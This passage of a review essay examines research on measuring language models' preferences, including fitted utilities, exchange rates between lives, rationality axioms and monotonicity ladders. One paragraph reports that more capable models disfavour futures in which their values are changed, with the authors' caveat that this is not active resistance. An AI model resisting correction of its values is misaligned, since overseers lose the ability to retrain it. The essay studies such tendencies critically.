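This is more than transitivity requires. The ranking of three cities in the first section fitted the utilities 3, 2 and 1 and the utilities 100, 2 and 1 equally well, but the two sets imply different values for a gamble between the best city and the worst. In the Thurstonian model, the gaps between utilities come from how often the language model picks one outcome over another. The same gaps also help predict how it ranks gambles, which is a real discovery. But the predictions still contain errors, and a language model would match them to some extent just by ranking each gamble somewhere between its best and worst outcomes.

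The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In one, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. Otherwise he burns out and leaves the company. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced the chance of promotion, the fit was much worse. This suggests that the models rely on what they know about how the world usually works, rather than just calculating from the numbers in the prompt.

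One result suggests that models' preferences may be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the distant future.

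But hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent change its mind as time passes. Suppose it divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 in a month, because $1,080 / 1.1 is only about $982. Yet it prefers $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, since it values these at about $470 and $455. After a year of waiting, it will want to take the smaller sum. The experiment always offered one sum immediately, so it did not test whether GPT-4o would reverse its choice like this.

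### Open-ended answers and internal activations

If the fitted utilities describe something general about a model, they should also predict its answers to open-ended questions. The researchers asked questions such as which single painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and separately fitted utilities to the possible answers. The most capable models named the option with the highest utility in over 60 per cent of cases.

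This is good evidence that the utilities are not merely a product of the A-or-B format. Mazeika and colleagues go further and suggest that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the scenario was hypothetical, and naming a painting to save is another way of stating a preference. It does not show that the model would work harder or give something up to save that painting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines that separate question.

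The researchers also looked for the utilities inside the networks, using linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. They recorded activations while a model read a description of one outcome, then trained the weights to predict that outcome's mean and variance. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they probed, the resulting utilities predicted which of two outcomes the model would choose little better than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, they did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to its choices.

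So large models hold enough information to rank an outcome before they see the alternative, which counts against the idea that they use a new standard for every pair. But a probe can find information that a network never uses when it chooses. The probe might also be detecting how positive a description sounds, which would predict most of the choices anyway. A more direct test would be to change the activations and check whether the choice changes, as Huang, Padó and Weeber did with policy statements.

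### Similar models, different characters

More capable models also had utilities more similar to each other's, even when different companies made them. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data causes it. The models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals clustered together on the left of the range of simulated American politicians.

Some convergence is unsurprising, since models that understand the outcomes will all prefer curing a disease to spreading one. The researchers also acknowledge that comparisons between models are weakened because each model judges an outcome against whatever it assumes the world is already like. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on news of a cure.

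The same network can produce very different utilities when it plays someone else. The researchers told a model to answer as various politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. This shows that the method can detect real differences in outlook, and it supports the view of Marks and colleagues that such preferences belong to a character. A fitted utility function describes the default assistant answering a particular kind of question, and a one-line instruction can produce a different one.

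Training can also change the utilities. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B simulate a citizens' assembly, playing six people for each question with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match how the simulated citizens voted. On questions left out of the training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open-ended questions, the share of cases in which it named the option with the highest utility fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

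More capable models tended to give low utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. We would expect this from an agent that wants to keep its values, although Mazeika and colleagues point out that it is not evidence that models actively resist change. Ordinary training readily changed the utilities of at least one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### What it means to answer "A" every time

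Suppose a language model always answers "A". Over twenty trials, ten with the two outcomes in each order, it picks each outcome ten times. The Thurstonian model then records a 50 per cent preference, as it would if the language model had chosen at random. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias, but it also hides how often the answers were unrelated to the content of the options.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right way to record such answers, because models answer "A" every time, or "B" every time, to express indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always took the money when offered $10,000, and always took the car when offered $1,000. GPT-4o's weakest preferences generally leaned towards "A", while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "B". Across many models, utilities also predicted held-out choices better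 when the researchers averaged over both orders.

The example shows that position matters most when the options are close in value, but not that answering "A" is a way of expressing indifference. A plain bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the answer only when the preference was too weak to overcome it. Averaging would also improve the predictions if this were the cause, by cancelling out the bias. Haonan Huang's formula for yes-no answers describes the same pattern, with a fixed bias that matters most when opinion is nearly balanced, and doesn't treat the answer as an expression of indifference.

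Being indifferent between two options is also different from being unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car, while someone who cannot compare the two may be just as undecided after the increase. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, the resulting 50 per cent scores could not all reflect indifference, because the three sums cannot all be worth the same as the car. Testing many prices between $1,000 and $10,000 would help to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, but the published example has only one price.

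In both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities were highly correlated across many changes of format. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages of code.

These checks are compatible with the discouraging results of the previous section. A correlation across a wide range of outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between a disaster and a gift, so it can stay high while many close choices change. A high correlation is therefore stronger evidence of whether a model prefers peace to war than of whether it slightly prefers one group of people to another.

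### Exchange rates between lives

The study's most widely discussed results concern differences of that kind. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a fitted utility function treats as equal in value to a given amount of another. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of several quantities of each good, such as the number of people in a country saved from terminal illness. They then fitted a curve to each good:

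U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here N is the quantity, ln is the natural logarithm, a measures how much utility rises with quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. The researchers left out goods that the curve fitted badly.

Suppose that a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and that b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. The two have equal utility when

ln N(US) + b(US) = ln N(Japan) + b(Japan),

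so N(US) / N(Japan) = e^2.3, which is about 10. The study reports roughly this rate for GPT-4o, with ten American lives equal to one Japanese life. It also reports that GPT-4o values the life of one atheist about as much as the lives of ten Christians, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The ratio also depends heavily on a. Suppose a is only 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. The rate is still ten to one, because 0.23 / 0.1 is 2.3. But if each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries combined with a weak response to the number of lives. Before concluding that a model puts a low value on American lives, we should check how strongly its choices depend on whether one person or a hundred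 people survive.

The logarithm also has odd implications. Going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. An agent that maximised the expected value of such a function would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 or 100, although the coin toss saves about 50 on average. Few people would hold that view of the value of life after careful thought. The curve may fit GPT-4o's answers closely, but that is no reason to treat it as showing the rates at which the model would trade some lives for others.

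The finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is harder still to interpret. The study measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a health economics unit that counts years in poor health for less. It is unclear what such a year would be for an AI. The outcomes also referred to "you", so a model trained on human writing might answer as a person would when offered more years of healthy life.

### Would GPT-4o trade ten lives for one?

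Mazeika and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers to hypothetical comparisons and fitted two curves to them. From those curves they derive a rate at which, they write, GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Taken literally, this predicts that GPT-4o would recommend a medical charity that could save one Japanese patient over another that could save nine Americans for the same money. The experiment did not have GPT-4o make any such recommendation.

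The prompt also does not clearly describe a trade. It presents the two options as observations about the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" This could mean which piece of news would be more welcome, and a preference between two pieces of news need not be a preference about whom to save. Hearing that ten Americans have recovered from a terminal illness does not imply that anyone in Japan has died. News of a rescue also implies that there was a danger, so learning that a hundred people survived a shipwreck on a normally calm lake is partly bad news.

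One way to remove the ambiguity is to state what happens to both groups in each option. In an informal rerun of the religion experiment with the original prompt, GPT-4o valued one atheist life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. When each option also stated who would die, the figure fell to 1.4. The exchange rates rely on an interpretation under which the two prompts pose the same choice, so the ratio should have stayed about the same.

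The study's lead researcher has replied that the prompts are deliberately about states of the world rather than actions, and that results were similar when the question specified that the patients would otherwise die. Forced choices are also standard in economics, and attitudes can matter even when nobody acts on them. For example, we would worry about a person who professed hatred of some nationality even if they hadn't assaulted anyone.

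That is a fair point, and a consistent bias in what a model says would be worth correcting. But it supports a weaker claim than the one about trading lives. The same researcher reported that letting models reason before answering moves the exchange rates much closer to one to one, and agreed that the models do not have a single utility function. Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o always chose "No preference" when that option was offered also fits the weaker claim. The ratio seems to describe models' quick answers to one kind of question.

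### Later fits

Other researchers have since used the same method on narrower subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied it to 144 scenarios about education and collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs, for a total of 102,960. Covering every pair avoids any distortion from choosing pairs adaptively, but it would be expensive for 500 outcomes. A narrow subject may also be a harder test than a list of outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids, because fewer of the comparisons have an obvious answer.

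*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fits on newer models, with between 136 and 168 outcomes in each subject area. It again presented every sampled pair in both orders and held back 5 per cent of all pairs for testing. When a model gave no usable answer, the researchers counted half a vote for each option. This keeps such cases in the data, but it has the same drawback as averaging over orders. A model that refuses to compare two groups of people looks the same as one that considers them equal.

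The replication also checked whether utility rose with the number of lives saved within the same country, religion or animal species. This is useful because a fit can be accurate overall and still put some obvious pairs in the wrong order. An exchange rate means little for a model that fails this check. Ajayi and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a model that prefers ten scholarships to a library should also prefer twenty.

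The exchange rates have varied from model to model. In an informal rerun with models from 2025, GPT-5 valued lives in most racial groups almost equally but valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of the others, while Grok 4 Fast valued all the groups about equally. Models whose overall utilities converge can evidently still differ greatly on particular questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests whether the rates also shift when the same model makes its choices as part of different tasks.

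The rerun also found that wording could matter more than the people described. Among the immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 placed the highest value on the lives of "undocumented immigrants" and the second lowest on those of "illegal aliens", although the two phrases refer to the same people. The choice of phrase is no reason to value the lives differently, even if a model might reasonably infer something about the speaker's attitude from it. Each phrase can have its own stable place in a transitive ranking, so a utility function could fit these choices perfectly without revealing the framing effect.

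## Testing the axioms of rational choice

A utility function can predict most of a model's choices without revealing contradictions among the rest. Some researchers therefore check directly whether the choices satisfy the axioms of rational choice, the conditions that must hold for a utility function to exist. Transitivity is the best known axiom.

### Which wrong is worse?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. The researchers distinguish between giving appropriate answers to moral questions and reaching those answers by weighing the values at stake. A model that weighs values should treat some wrongs as worse than others, so its choices should be transitive. Cycles in its choices would be evidence that it doesn't weigh values, though transitive choices wouldn't prove that it does.

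The researchers used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the basic kinds of moral concern: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each test sentence described a violation of one principle. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty. The sentences came in six blocks of seven, from the most severe violations to the mildest. The researchers presented all 21 pairs in each block in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices. The five models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, produced 60 sets in all.

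Wasson and colleagues asked the model to reply with only the number of the worse situation, 1 or 2. They read the probability of each number directly from the model instead of sampling answers, which avoids random variation. To do this, they had to leave out Claude, for which these probabilities are not available, and turn off reasoning, the text that many newer models write before they answer. A model might choose differently after reasoning about a case.

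The researchers applied three tests to each of the 60 sets. The most lenient requires a single ranking of the seven principles that the model follows at least half the time on every pair, and 36 sets passed. A stricter version raises that threshold to nine times in ten, and only 8 sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. The third test allows a model to have several transitive rankings and pick one at random for each answer. Only 13 sets passed, none of them from Gemini or Llama.

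A mixture of rankings can explain some cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent, and A over C only 40 per cent. No single ranking fits, but the model could be using the ranking A > B > C 40 per cent of the time, and B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A 20 per cent each. Now suppose it always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. A single ranking fits by the lenient test, but no mixture does, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

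The mixture test allows no error. A model fails it if it prefers A to B and B to C with certainty but A to C with only 98 per cent certainty. Several sets passed the nine-in-ten test but failed this one, so the figure of 13 overstates how inconsistent the models are.

The lenient test is also harder to pass than it sounds, because a set of seven options contains 35 triples and a cycle in any one of them is enough to fail. Of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns of choice in a set, only 0.24 per cent contain no cycle, so a random chooser would almost never pass. Choices within a set were mostly consistent, even in the sets that failed, which usually contained only one or two cycles. The cycles that Wasson and colleagues list add up to 39 in 2,100 triples, or just under 2 per cent, which is not far from the rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

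### The same pairs in reverse

The ranking itself was much less stable. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block, reversing the presentation order changed either the ranking or the cycles. Some changes were small, such as GPT-5.2 swapping authority and sanctity in the first block. But in the fourth block, Grok ranked physical care as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of the six blocks, DeepSeek did for one, and the other three models did for none.

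A bias towards one position can even produce a ranking with no cycles. Suppose a researcher orders every pair by the same list, so that authority always comes before fairness, and fairness before loyalty. A model that always answers "1" will rank authority above fairness and fairness above loyalty. It would pass all three tests without making any moral judgment, and reversing the order within each pair would reverse its ranking.

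Changes in ranking between severity blocks are easier to defend, because the acts are different. The sanctity violation is a drunk man propositioning people in a bar in one block and a morgue worker eating pizza off a corpse in another, and these need not hold the same place in a ranking. The sentences within a block also differ in severity. The original raters judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation in every block, so a model that ranks physical care above loyalty may be responding to how bad the acts are rather than to the kind of value they violate.

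### How averaging can create an ordering

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts before looking for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues did this by averaging each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. With the averaged probabilities, four of the five models passed both the lenient test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people do. Yet before averaging, Gemini had not passed the mixture test on any of its 12 sets.

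A small example shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that a model picks the first option over the second:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Context 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | cycle: A beats C, C beats B, B beats A |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.675 | ranking: A, B, C |

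The model's preferences form a cycle in both contexts, but the cycles run in opposite directions. In each context, the model has one fairly strong preference for A over another option, which outweighs the weak opposite preference in the other context when the two are averaged. The averages form a transitive ranking, even though the model's preferences are not transitive in either context.

Averaging can also make transitive choices cyclic, as in Condorcet's paradox. Llama's separate sets contained at most five cycles each, but its averaged choices contained eleven. On the mixture test, however, averaging can turn a failure into a pass but not the reverse, because if every separate set is a mixture of transitive rankings, their average is too.

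Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings match none of the separate ones. This is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block.

They also averaged over both presentation order and the severity blocks. Averaging over order is a reasonable way to cancel out position bias, but that justification doesn't extend to the severity blocks, which describe different acts. A ranking that appears only after pooling the blocks summarizes many judgments, and may not be a standard that the model applies to any of them.

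### One noisy ranking or several?

Cycles also occur without pooling different prompts. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models compared pairs of items, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

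The researchers tested a stronger condition than transitivity: if a model usually chooses A over B, and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. A model that chose from a single ranking, with the same kind of noise on every option, would satisfy this condition. All the models violated it more than chance would explain, even when the researchers analysed each prompt wording and presentation order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

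This does not rule out the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, which lets some options be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. The model predicts that y beats z 84 per cent of the time but x beats z only 75 per cent of the time. The condition fails even though one set of utilities produced all the choices.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings, treating some answers as coin tosses. The mixture often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. It needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the car dilemmas. For Gemma 4 31B, it needed one for the dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Few of the sets in Wasson and colleagues' study fitted a mixture, but their test required an exact fit. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking does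 without fitting them exactly.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds many perspectives, absorbed from authors and annotators with different values. Their factual tasks make this less convincing, because OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings to compare city populations, where there is one right answer and values play no part. Some of the extra rankings probably reflect different ways of guessing.

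### Four axioms for gambles

An agent needs more than transitivity to have a utility function that also covers gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that choices maximise expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, turned each into a test for language models:

| Axiom | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
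| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | The model gives the same choice when the options swap places. |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not form a cycle. | The model compares all three pairs in a triple. |
| Continuity | If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises, it should switch to the gamble once. |
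| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into two options does not reverse the preference between them. | A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67 per cent chance of $30 to a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. |

Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. Models scored slightly lower when a prompt told them to act as if they felt an emotion such as fear, or when their activations were changed in a way meant to have a similar effect.

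These tests differ in what they reveal about preferences. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's money. Given that goal, the right answers follow by arithmetic, so a high score shows that the model can calculate and follow an instruction. It would not be surprising if reasoning helped with that. The completeness test measures whether a model ignores the order of the options, which is closer to stability. The transitivity test did not need to impose a goal, and some of its questions were moral, but some were also easy. In one triple, lying saves a life, while telling the truth and staying silent both result in a death.

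A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain its answer. When Tak and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model whether it would prefer $20 or $30, it wrote that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered with the letter for $30.

### An option that should make no difference

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose investments without telling them what to aim for. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return might vary. One might offer 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. The models replied with a single letter and did not reason first.

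Every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. The transitivity score measures how often a model that ranked A above B and B above C also ranked A above C. Choosing at random would give a score of about 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86, and all the other models scored between 0.96 and 1. All the models were risk-averse, but to different degrees.

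The weakest results concerned the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a third investment offers 4 per cent with a standard deviation of 25, which makes it worse than both of the others. Adding it to the menu gives no reason to change one's mind about the first two. Buchanan and Foster required the odds between the original options to stay exactly the same. They also offered the models two identical investments, to see whether both labels received equal probability. A score of 1 is perfect in every column:

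| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The score in the last column is 2 / (1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change, and Gemma's 0.12 to a change of about fifteenfold. Even a change that large may not affect the choice. If the odds in favour of one investment fall from 15,000:1 to 1,000:1, the model will still pick it almost every time.

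This measure therefore gives decisive models lower scores. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of a model to have the same attitude to risk but to express it with increasing strength, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. The low scores are good evidence that the strength of a preference depends on the menu, but weaker evidence that the ranking depends on it too. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking is fairly stable.

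The even worse scores for identical options matter less, because picking the first of two identical investments does no harm. Position bias is a problem when it determines choices between different investments. In the seven open-weight models, it never did so when one investment was better on both return and risk. It determined 14 per cent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent when the researchers had designed the two options to be about equally good. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed bias matters most when a preference is weak.

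### Why the results differ

The headline figures make the disagreement over transitivity look larger than it is. Wasson and colleagues count a whole set as failing if it contains a single cycle, while Buchanan and Foster report the share of individual triples that are consistent. Few triples are cyclic in either study.

The two studies also treat presentation order differently. Buchanan and Foster average over the two orders before they test for transitivity, which removes most position bias and shows whether a model has consistent preferences underneath it. Wasson and colleagues test each order separately, which leaves the bias in and shows whether the model's actual answers would be consistent for someone who sees only one order, as users normally do.

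The subject matter probably plays a part too. An investment here consists of two numbers, and a model that weighs them in any fixed way will be transitive. Moral wrongs such as killing stray cats and insulting one's country are not so simple to compare. But moral questions cannot be the whole explanation, since Chawla and colleagues found violations of their stronger condition even for the populations of cities.

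The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Tak and colleagues found that it improved compliance with the axioms. But when Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing, position bias grew in all four, even relative to the weight the models gave to returns. One model also switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Buchanan and Foster describe all the models in their study as non-thinking, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason before they answer. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the moral rankings they studied more orderly.

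### Coherence as a training penalty

If researchers can measure violations, developers could train models to avoid them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a way to do this without human feedback or correct answers. It relies on representation theorems, which prove that behaviour satisfies certain axioms exactly when some objective could explain it. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, and penalise the model during training in proportion to how far those answers are from satisfying the axioms.

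The simplest case concerns probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60 per cent chance to rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance to no rain. By its own estimates, it should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and another 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. If it bought both, it would spend 60 cents and get back 50, whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss for a fixed total stake, here 10 cents per dollar. Bruno de Finetti proved that this loss is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

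Other theorems cover choices among goods at different prices and among investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. For goods, the penalty reflects how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a test of this kind in 2023, but that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Choices can conflict in more ways when there are more goods.

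Andrews does not test the proposal, but Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B with related penalties. Before any training, the model scored 0.92 for ignoring irrelevant alternatives. Training it to be almost neutral towards risk, without most of the penalties, lowered this to 0.36, and adding them raised it to 0.95. For a more risk-averse version, adding the penalties raised the score from 0.59 to 0.80 but reduced transitivity from almost 1 to 0.96. So the penalties worked, but mostly by reversing a decline that the rest of the training had caused.

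Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals, so training for coherence could only supplement other training. The proposal would also count it as a violation if the model changed its answer when the same problem was described differently, so it would train for stability as well as coherence. It would then have to avoid penalizing reasonable changes. A young investor and a retired one need not choose the same portfolio, for example, so Andrews suggests giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions.

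## Changing the stakes and the task around a choice

The axioms test whether choices among a fixed set of options are consistent with one another. A model could pass every such test and still choose oddly when an option gets slightly better or worse, or when the same choice comes up during another task. Researchers have begun to test both changes, by strengthening or weakening an outcome in steps and by asking for a choice as part of a writing task or a game.

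### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's preference for an outcome holds when the outcome improves. They took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step scale with the original in the middle. They left out outcomes that differ only in amount, such as sums of money, which are probably the easiest for a model to rank in order.

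Ajayi and colleagues give an example ladder about happiness. At the bottom step, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. The fourth step is the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes." At the top step, the person feels happier than ever before.

A model might fail because a ladder is badly made, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, check 146 ladders. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 put its seven steps in exactly the intended order and chose the better step in at least 95 per cent of pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. This check was lenient, because the researchers did not reject ladders with inconclusive results. Of the 146 ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders had inconclusive results.

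In the happiness ladder, for example, the fourth step is a plain sentence of seven words, while the steps on either side each have more than twenty. A model that responds to the style of a description could make a mistake there even if its view of happiness is steady. That would still be a failure of stability, but the cause would be framing rather than confusion about what is better.

The main experiment compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. The model answered each comparison 20 times, ten with each option first. For one ladder and one alternative, this gives seven win rates, which form a curve. A model that prefers higher steps should never choose the ladder option less often as it improves:

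p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

Strict monotonicity is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves that satisfy this rule. A curve with even one dip fails. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for happiness and the alligator failed because the model chose happiness less often at step four than at step three, and less often at step seven than at step six.

Ajayi and colleagues describe such failures as cycles, but only some of them are. If a model usually chooses step three over the alligator and the alligator over step four, while ranking step four above step three, its preferences form a cycle. If it chooses happiness over the alligator 90 per cent of the time at step three and 80 per cent at step four, there is no cycle, because it still usually chooses happiness at both steps. The rule is closer to the stronger condition that Chawla and colleagues tested, which concerns how often a model chooses an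 option as well as which option it usually chooses.

Across 16 configurations (some models appear both with and without reasoning), strict monotonicity averaged 59.5 per cent. It ranged from 10.1 per cent for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without post-training, to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but their choices often didn't follow that order when they compared the steps with something else.

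The models responded to the ladders. For 95.1 per cent of model and ladder pairs, a statistical formula that included the step number predicted unseen choices better than the same formula with the step numbers shuffled. A chooser that ignored the ladder and gave a fixed but random answer to each version of a prompt would also do much worse on the main measure, with only about 3 per cent of its curves passing.

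### What a high score can hide

A completely flat curve also passes. Anyone would prefer even slight contentment to nuclear war, so comparing the two doesn't test whether the chooser can rank degrees of happiness. A model that always answered "A" would score 100 per cent for strict monotonicity, because its averaged win rate would be 50 per cent at every step.

This worry applies to the top-scoring model, Opus 4.6, which had notably flat curves. With reasoning, it passed on 80.1 per cent of curves, but a separate statistical test found a reliable upward trend in only 58.0 per cent, the lowest figure of any configuration. So at least 22 per cent of its curves passed without a reliable trend. Opus may well be coherent, since a decisive model will often prefer the same side at every step. But its score is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, and a fairer measure would count only the curves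 that change.

Chance could push scores the other way. An orderly chooser might pick the ladder option 50 per cent of the time at one step and 55 per cent at the next. With 20 independent trials at each step, the second step would have the lower win rate about a third of the time. Few curves with six small increases like this would be free of dips.

Ajayi and colleagues ran their trials at temperature 0, though, so repeats of a prompt should be almost identical and sampling noise explains little. But temperature 0 can also exaggerate small changes. If the underlying probability of choosing happiness slips from 51 to 49 per cent between two steps, the recorded win rate can fall from 100 per cent to zero. Most win rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and Ajayi and colleagues call these decisive commitments, but weak preferences also look decisive at temperature 0. The trend test also wrongly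 treats twenty near-copies of one answer as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68 per cent on life and species but only 38 per cent on personal freedom and 40 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, and that failures would have been even across subjects if the models were merely imprecise. That is plausible, but the test set contains four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and only one about religion, so a single awkward ladder could explain the low score on religion.

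### Reasoning helps more than scale, at least in one family

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable. The ladders don't show this. Among the three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one scored highest, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, scored 60.0 per cent, which is higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in either mode.

Turning on reasoning made a larger difference in the GPT-5.4 family than moving to a bigger model:

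| Strict monotonicity | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | +32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | +20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | +4.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | +2.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | −8.8 |

Nano with reasoning beat the full-sized model without it. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. When reasoning was on, the researchers capped output at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the other three, so the comparison does not hold the amount of reasoning constant.

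Reasoning might also have raised the scores by making the curves flatter. In all three GPT-5.4 models, a smaller share of curves had a reliable upward trend when reasoning was on. But flattening can't fully explain Nano's higher score. With reasoning, 58.2 per cent of its curves passed and 76.8 per cent had a reliable trend, so at least 35 per cent did both, compared with only 25.3 per cent that passed without reasoning, with or without a reliable trend. The same calculation doesn't rule out flattening as the full explanation for the two larger models.

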